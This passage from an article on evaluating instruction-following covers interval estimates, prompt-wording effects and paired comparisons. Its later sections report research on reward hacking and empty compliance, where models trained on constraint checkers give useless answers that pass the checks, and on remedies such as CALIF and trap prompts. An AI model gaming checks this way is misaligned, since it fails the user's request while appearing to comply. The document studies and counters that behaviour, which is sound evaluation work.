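For the nine models above, the mean is 43.4%, the worst form scores 33.8% and the gap is 21.1 points. As violation rates, the mean is 56.6% and the worst form is 66.2%, with the same gap.

The mean is the best single figure if users will phrase the rule in many ways. A company that controls its own prompt should instead pick the wording that works best and report its rate. The worst form and the gap depend on which wordings the evaluator tried, since adding a wording can make them worse but never better. Figures for the nine models together can also hide differences between models. Opus has a gap of 47.3 points, more than twice the combined figure.

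Wording can change a ranking too. Zhan and colleagues compared the plain wording with "Use no word count except N" in the panel of eleven models. With the second wording, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead, and 13 of the 54 untied model pairs (24.1%) changed order.

Some of those changes would have happened even without rewording. When Zhan and colleagues ran the plain wording twice on these models, 5 of 55 pairs (9.1%) changed order between the two runs. The 24.1% is well above that, but another of their wordings reordered only 7.4% of pairs, which looks like ordinary noise.

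Requiring a model to pass every version of a prompt is a stricter test. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built ten related prompts for each of the 541 in IFEval and counted a case as a success only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to about 78%. Some of the related prompts changed the word limit or added another constraint, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone. If failures were independent and wording had no effect, requiring ten passes would still lower 95.9% to 66%.

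### An interval for a small number of violations

Even with one fixed wording, a rate from a limited number of outputs is only an estimate. Suppose the online shop finds 4 violations in 100 outputs. A 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the rate it would find over a very large number of similar reviews. For a measured rate p, n outputs and z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

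half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 0.04 and n = 100, these become:

centre = (0.04 + 0.0192) ÷ 1.0384 = 0.0570

half-width = 1.96 × √(0.000384 + 0.000096) ÷ 1.0384 = 0.0414

The interval therefore runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. With 40 violations in 1,000 outputs, the rate would still be 4%, but the interval would narrow to between 3.0% and 5.4%.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), gives 0.2% to 7.8% for the shop. It works badly when the violation rate is near zero, as a good model's should be. If the shop found no violations in 100 outputs, this formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the model could never fail. The Wilson interval would be 0% to 3.7%.

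Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the familiar confidence interval formula for language model tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this formula is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail data. There is little reason to use the older formula for a violation rate, since a Wilson interval takes one line of code.

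### Resampling by task

Wilson's formula assumes that outputs are independent, but outputs from the same task usually aren't. If a model misinterprets the rule in one instruction, it may break that rule on item after item.

Suppose a test has ten tasks with 100 outputs each. The model breaks the rule in 40 outputs of one task and never in the other nine. The overall rate is 4%, and treating the outputs as 1,000 independent observations gives the narrow interval of 3.0% to 5.4%. But the result depends almost entirely on whether the test happened to include that one task. A bootstrap by task takes this into account:

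1. Draw ten tasks at random from the ten, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
2. Take all the outputs of each task drawn, and count a task's outputs twice if it came up twice.
3. Calculate the violation rate.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the rates as the interval.

In this example, about 35% of the draws leave out the bad task and give a rate of zero, while others include it two or three times. The interval runs from 0% to 12%. The lower limit is too low, since the model did break the rule, and ten tasks are too few for a precise interval by any method. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are generally too narrow in small samples. Still, 0% to 12% reflects the uncertainty about other tasks much better than 3.0% to 5.4%.

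Real tests show effects of similar size. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on games, resampling whole groups of related trials widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1.

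The right unit to resample depends on the claim. If the shop has one instruction and only wants to know how the model will handle more reviews, it can treat reviews by different customers as roughly independent and use the Wilson interval. A claim about format rules in general needs many tasks. The wrong-format rate on He and colleagues' held-out English tasks comes from only five tasks, no matter how many outputs each one has.

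In the original WISE panel, the "avoid" wording reduced compliance by 20.5 points. The interval for that reduction ran from 12.9 to 29.0 points when Zhan and colleagues resampled companies, models and requests, and from 17.8 to 23.1 when they kept the eleven models fixed and resampled only the requests. The wider interval suits a claim about models in general, and the narrower one a claim about those eleven.

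Paraphrases of the same question are not independent, so testing 100 items in four wordings doesn't give 400 independent results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason.

### Repeated generations

A model can give different outputs to the same prompt, so collecting several outputs per item makes the violation rate steadier. Suppose 100 items with three outputs each produce 12 violations, a rate of 4%. If the model failed all three times on four items, the repeats added almost no information, and the interval should stay close to the 1.6% to 9.8% for 4 in 100. If it failed once on each of 12 items, the outputs behave more like 300 separate observations, with an interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. Retrying may fix the occasional failures in the second case, but not the consistent ones in the first.

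The simplest safe method is to calculate each item's violation rate over its outputs, then average those rates across items. Extra outputs per item have diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, where the items' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two outputs per item reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half. More outputs can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of items.

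Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, makes outputs more repeatable. Miller advises against doing this just to steady a score, because it changes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

Repeating a test on one day doesn't protect against changes to the model. DeepSeek Chat complied with the plain wording in 36.3% and 34.0% of outputs in the two early WISE panels, but in 49.3% in the later control panel. The most likely reason is that the name "deepseek-chat" refers to whichever version the company currently serves.

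### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, an evaluator should compare their answers item by item. Suppose model A breaks a rule on 15 of 100 items and model B on 7.

| | B breaks the rule | B follows it |
|---|---|---|
| A breaks the rule | 6 | 9 |
| A follows it | 1 | 84 |

The two rates differ by 8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 16.6 if the evaluator treats them as independent. This interval includes zero, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the models are equally good.

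For a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts B's result from A's on each item. This gives 1 on nine items, −1 on one and 0 on the other 90. The average is still 0.08, but the standard error now comes from these differences:

standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of items) = 0.307 ÷ 10 = 0.031

The interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 3.1 points, or about 2 to 14, which excludes zero. Pairing helps because the six items on which both models failed are not evidence of which model is better.

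The models' results differ on only ten items, so an exact test is a sensible check. If the models were equally good, each of the ten items would be as likely to favor A as B, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen about 2% of the time. With several tasks, the evaluator should also resample tasks, keeping both models' results together.

Combining pairing with repetition makes smaller differences between models detectable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that on HumanEval, a test of 164 coding problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to distinguish them. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

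### Refusals and unusable outputs

As with empty outputs, an evaluator can either drop refusals and other unusable outputs or count them as violations. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, from October 2026, leaves such runs out of the denominator and reports their number beside each rate. There were 33 among its 2,337 runs, with causes that included refusals, format failures and provider errors. The paper acknowledges that this treatment favours a model that refuses to start a hard task.

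That decision determines which of its two best models comes first:

| Unanswered runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 26 of 120 (21.7%) | 27 of 123 (22.0%) |
| Counted as violations | 29 of 123 (23.6%) | 27 of 123 (22.0%) |
| Counted as compliant | 26 of 123 (21.1%) | 27 of 123 (22.0%) |

In all three of its unanswered runs, Opus refused to start a task in which a user presses the agent to delete records that company policy requires it to keep. A correct agent would refuse to delete them, so counting these runs as violations seems harsh. In any case, both models have a 95% interval of 15% to 29%, so the benchmark rightly puts them in the same tier.

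The choice can matter far more when there are more refusals. Suppose model A refuses 20 of the shop's 100 reviews and breaks the format in 4 of the other 80, while model B answers all 100 and breaks the format in 8. If refusals are left out, A's violation rate is 5% and B's is 8%. Counting refusals as violations raises A's rate to 24%, well above B's 8%. The shop needs the 24% figure to plan its work, because an employee has to handle every review without a usable label. The 5% figure helps it decide whether A's formatting needs repair.

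Leaving out refusals also complicates a paired comparison, because the two models may refuse different items. The evaluator can restrict the comparison to items that both models answered and report how many items this removes.

A failed connection or faulty software, rather than the model, may cause an unusable output. A request that fails because of the connection should be retried, and software may save only part of a response. In WISE, the saved outputs of Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about three words whether the target was 8 or 12, and about 10% of the saved outputs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were empty. Zhan and colleagues had not kept the raw responses, so they couldn't rule out a text extraction error, and they excluded both models from their main comparisons. Saving the raw responses and the reason the model stopped would have helped to identify the cause.

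### What a reported rate should state

Evaluators have no settled standard to follow here. In early 2026 the US standards agency invited comments on draft practices, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". For a violation rate, a reader needs at least the following:

- the number of violations and the number of outputs to which the rule applied, such as "4 of 100", along with the number of tasks and items
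- the exact wording of the instruction or, if there were several, the rate for each one, the mean, the worst and the gap
- the model's exact version, the dates of the test, the temperature and reasoning settings, and the number of outputs per item
- a 95% interval, the method used to calculate it, and the unit of resampling
- for a comparison, the difference between the models with its own interval, and whether the comparison was paired
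- the number of refused, empty, cut-off and failed outputs, listed by cause, and how the rate treats them
- the checker's version, whether it was strict or loose, how it matched labels or counted words, and how often an audit found it wrong in each direction
- any rule that the evaluator changed after seeing results, with the rate before and after (on the Era benchmark, one such change raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 22%)

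## Answers that pass every check and fail the request

ROUGE can give a high score to an answer that breaks a rule. The violation rates have the opposite fault, because an answer can break no rules and still be useless. Suppose the online shop gives a model a review and this instruction:

> Say why the customer is unhappy, in at most ten words. Put the answer in double angle brackets, like `<<reason>>`.

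The reference is `<<The battery died after two days>>`.

| Output | Useful? | Breaks a rule? | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<<The battery failed within two days>>` | yes | no | 0.67 |
| `The battery died after two days` | yes | yes | 1.00 |
| `<<reason>>` | no | no | 0.00 |
| `Please see the review above` | no | yes | 0.18 |

The checker accepts the first and third outputs, although the third only copies the placeholder from the instruction. ROUGE scores the useful outputs above the useless ones, but it gives the highest score to the useful output without brackets. An evaluator needs both columns to find the one output the shop wants.

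*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model asked for a blog title returns only `<<title>>`. This is empty compliance, where the output satisfies the constraints but ignores the request. A stricter checker could reject the word "reason", but `<<unhappy>>` would still pass.

### High scores on IFBench

Empty compliance affects IFBench, a benchmark that Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2025 and many developers use. Most of its 300 prompts combine a real user's request with one or two of 58 constraints, such as using exactly a given number of numerals or starting with a verb. A program checks the constraints, and the score is the share of prompts on which the model satisfies all of them, whether or not it answered the request.

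Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured answer quality, which this score leaves out. They ran frontier models on IFBench and had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol rate from 1 to 10 how well each output answered the request, ignoring the constraints. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to get lower ratings.

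The models could handle the requests. When Yoon and colleagues removed the constraints, all the models they compared this way got high ratings. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, and they fell most for the models with the highest constraint scores.

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantial explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required the response to include exactly five numbers, the model's whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The judges rated this 2.00, but IFBench gave it full credit. The added rule doesn't justify this answer, because an explanation containing five numbers is not hard to write.

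### Using the checker as a training reward

A checker can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If short, useless answers are the easiest way to pass, the model can learn to write them. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets better at earning the reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

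Yoon and colleagues trained small models this way on about 95,000 prompts, each with one to five constraints, and rewarded each answer for the share of constraints it satisfied. They used two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. Across these five settings, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in every setting, and its average dropped from 4.51 to 2.96.

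One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four terms, each with "!?!?" before it, and defined none of them. Another prompt asked what a piece of Python code does and allowed no word to appear more than five times. Before training, the model gave a correct short explanation that passed the check and got a rating of 7. After training, its entire answer was "config", which also passed but got a 1.

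Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen the problem when they introduced IFBench. Training raised their Tülu model's IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6 but lowered its AlpacaEval score on general requests from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords in bold but never worked out the price cut.

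Training on checkers can also harm released models, though the evidence is less direct. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version trained with reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but got lower quality ratings than the version before it. That training also included other tasks, so the constraint checker may not be the only cause.

An evaluator can test for known shortcuts directly. Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts for this purpose and kept them out of training. A program looks in the answers for copied placeholders, dummy list entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. They report

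hack rate = trap prompts whose answer shows at least one shortcut ÷ all trap prompts

The hack rate fell from 14.53% to 7.60% when an LLM checked whether each answer fulfilled the purpose of the instruction and only answers that did were rewarded. The traps used to measure the hack rate can't detect a shortcut that nobody thought of, so the true rate of answers that pass the checks but fail the request could be higher.

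### CALIF

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy called CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), which needs no judge during training. It uses the probability that the original model assigns to an answer given only the request. For a request to explain some code, the reply "Config" has a very low probability, much lower than that of a proper explanation.

The measure is the average log-likelihood:

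ℓ = average over the answer's tokens of log(probability of the token, given the request and the earlier tokens)

It is normally negative, and closer to zero for more predictable text. An average of −1.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 30%, and −6 to about 0.25%. CALIF uses it as follows:

1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them.
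2. The original model calculates ℓ for both answers, given the request alone. The value for the constrained answer becomes the lower bound and the value for the free answer becomes the upper bound.
3. During training, the program checks each new answer, and the original model calculates its ℓ in the same way.
4. If ℓ is below the lower bound, the answer gets the ordinary checker reward. If ℓ is between the bounds and the answer satisfies at least one constraint, it gets the checker reward plus 0.1. If ℓ is above the upper bound, it gets nothing.

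(If the bounds come out in the wrong order, no answer gets the bonus, and only the upper bound applies.)

Suppose a prompt has one constraint and the bounds on ℓ are −1.5 and −0.9. The one-word answer "Config" passes the check with an ℓ of −6 and gets a reward of 1. A full explanation that passes with an ℓ of −1.2 gets 1.1. If the explanation breaks the constraint, it gets 0.

The bonus is only 0.1, but training compares eight answers to the same prompt, so it can determine which of two passing answers becomes more likely. However, CALIF doesn't penalize "config", so training still reinforces that answer if it is the only one of the eight that passes.

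The upper bound looks odd at first, since a more probable answer seems better. But repetitive text is also very probable, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. Yoon and colleagues showed this by changing the reward for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
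| Checker only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checker plus a bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

With an unlimited likelihood bonus, the model wrote long, repetitive answers that were worse than the short ones. Only the version with both bounds improved constraint satisfaction without lowering quality. A simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, restored quality to 3.98 but left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, so the training achieved almost nothing.

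Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, while quality stayed about the same, at 4.59. This gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half of what training on the checker alone produced. On three other benchmarks, which also assess content, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checker alone beat them in 14.

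CALIF seems good at preventing damage, but not at making weak answers good. It treats the original model's answers as the standard, and those averaged only 4.51 out of 10. A fluent answer with a wrong fact could also be probable enough to earn the bonus.

Pyatkin and colleagues had tried adding a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This kept the AlpacaEval score at 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30 instead of 44.6. Both remedies lose much of the gain in compliance, which suggests that a good part of that gain came from answers that neglected the request.

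### Hard constraints and biased judges

Obeying a constraint can lower the quality of an answer. IFBench includes a rule that each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, and even the best summary that obeys it will be poor. Some of its constraints, such as "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests," forbid an answer altogether. A model that obeys would probably get a low rating from a judge who sees the request without the constraint, although it did exactly what the user asked.

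Constraints that forbid answering can't explain most of the loss. If IFBench uses its 58 constraints about equally often, the two that clearly tell the model not to answer the request affect about ten of the 300 prompts. Even if obeying them lowered the rating from 9 to 1 on all ten, the overall average would fall by less than 0.3 points, compared with the 1.55-point drop after checker training.

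The best evidence comes from prompts on which the model passed the check both before and after training. On these prompts, quality fell by 1.26 points on average after training on the checker alone, but rose by 0.01 with CALIF. The difficulty of the constraints can't explain the drop, since the prompts and constraints stayed the same.

On prompts where the model failed the check before training and passed it afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points. This figure is harder to interpret because breaking the rule gave the earlier answers an advantage. The loss with CALIF was only 0.28 points, but CALIF may have learned to pass on easier prompts.

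The frontier results are weaker evidence of neglect. They compare different models, or answers with and without the constraint, and neither comparison separates the loss of quality that a constraint makes unavoidable from the loss caused by poor effort. The DeepSeek answer clearly showed poor effort, but one example can't show how common such answers are.

Separate experiments suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, added trivial rules to 40 requests for explanations and advice, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". The seven models tested usually obeyed the rules, but GPT-4o rated their answers 17% to 48% lower for comprehensiveness. Ten people who did not know which answer was which also found large losses.

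They then had three of the models write freely and rewrite the answer to fit the rule. The rewritten answers kept 59% to 96% of the original length, compared with 13% to 52% when the models had to follow the rule from the start, so the models could write much fuller answers that obeyed it. An evaluator can use the same procedure to estimate how much loss in quality a constraint makes unavoidable. If the rewritten answer passes the check and gets a better rating than the direct one, the model could have done better. The models in this experiment were mostly small and none was recent, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

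The other objection is that the quality ratings come from LLM judges, which tend to favour long answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the decided comparisons. Longer summaries may contain more of the important facts, so that figure alone doesn't prove bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) gives better evidence. When people called two responses equal and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time.

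Training on the checker shortened the smallest model's answers by about two-thirds. The judges' prompt also asked about depth and creativity, which are hard to show in a short answer, so some of the measured loss may be a penalty for brevity.

However, judges don't score answers on length alone. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on answers padded with filler and on answers with part of the content missing. All five could recognise the more complete answer, and Claude slightly preferred the unpadded one. Only a very poor judge would prefer a full explanation to "config" just because it was longer. The direction of the result is therefore convincing, but the exact drop of 1.55 points is less reliable.

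The problem doesn't arise in mathematics, because a program can check the final answer. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3 8B on constraint checkers and tested it on MathIF and ReasonIF, two sets of mathematics questions with added rules. The rules apply to the whole response in MathIF and to the reasoning in ReasonIF.

| Test | Model | Correct | Follows the rules | Both |
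|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF | before training | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| MathIF | after training | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |
| ReasonIF | before training | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| ReasonIF | after training | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% |

After training on a checker, compliance on MathIF rose by 18 points, but the share of answers that were both correct and compliant rose by only about five. The share of compliant answers that were correct fell from about 38% to 34%. Accuracy did not collapse, though, so training on a checker doesn't always ruin the answers.

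### Choosing the quality measure

Evaluators should measure quality and violations on the same outputs. A separate mathematics or knowledge test can't replace this, because a model's score on it can barely change while its answers to general requests get worse. The training that lowered the score of Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model by 12 points on AlpacaEval, for example, lowered it by only about a point on school mathematics and two on MMLU.

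It also helps to report how many of the passing outputs are useless:

empty-compliance rate = passing outputs below a minimum quality ÷ all passing outputs

Suppose 45 of model A's 100 outputs pass the checks but 20 of those are useless, while 35 of model B's 100 pass and three are useless. A has the lower violation rate, but B produces 32 usable answers and A produces 25. The evaluator should set the minimum quality for a usable answer before seeing the results.

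The right quality measure depends on the request, so He and colleagues chose a different one for each task. Accuracy is best when there is one correct answer, as with labels, multiple-choice questions and mathematics. F1 suits lists of extracted entities, and for code the evaluator can run tests. These measures are easy to compute and don't reward length, but they can't measure the quality of an explanation.

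ROUGE works reasonably well when the request largely determines the content and the references are good, as with many summaries. Skopek and colleagues compared ROUGE with LLM judges and also found that it did well with strong references. *BLEUBERI* (2025) found that BLEU's agreement with human preferences came close to that of strong reward models and improved with more references. The references should obey the constraint too, or a good short answer will score lower than a long one.

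ROUGE can detect a placeholder, but it is a poor choice when one word can make an answer false. The wrong answer `<<The battery died after two years>>` passes the shop's check and scores 0.83 on ROUGE, while the correct answer, "failed within two days", scores 0.67.

Open-ended requests, such as requests for advice or explanations, usually need an LLM judge. The judge should see the constraint and rate how well the output answers the request within it, leaving violations to the checker. A judge that doesn't see the constraint may mark down a 50-word answer for lacking the depth of a 500-word one.

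The measured loss in quality also depends on how the judge compares answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that the trivial rules lowered the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's answers by only 3.5% when a judge rated each answer on its own. When the same judge saw each answer next to the unconstrained one, comprehensiveness fell by 23.4%. Side-by-side comparison is better at revealing missing content, though the fuller answer may also make the shorter one look worse than it is. In a check of their results, Yoon and colleagues showed their judge each pair in both orders, which reduces the effect of position. Their judge preferred CALIF's answers in 1,065 of 1,500 pairs and those from checker-only training in 222.

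People should rate quality when mistakes would have serious consequences or the judge hasn't been tested on that kind of task. They can rarely read every output, but they can rate a random sample of those that pass, and an evaluator can compare their ratings with the judge's. It also helps to have them rate the shortest passing outputs and those with the lowest quality scores, since these are the most likely to pass the checks without answering the request. Reading even twenty of these would probably have revealed the problem with "config".
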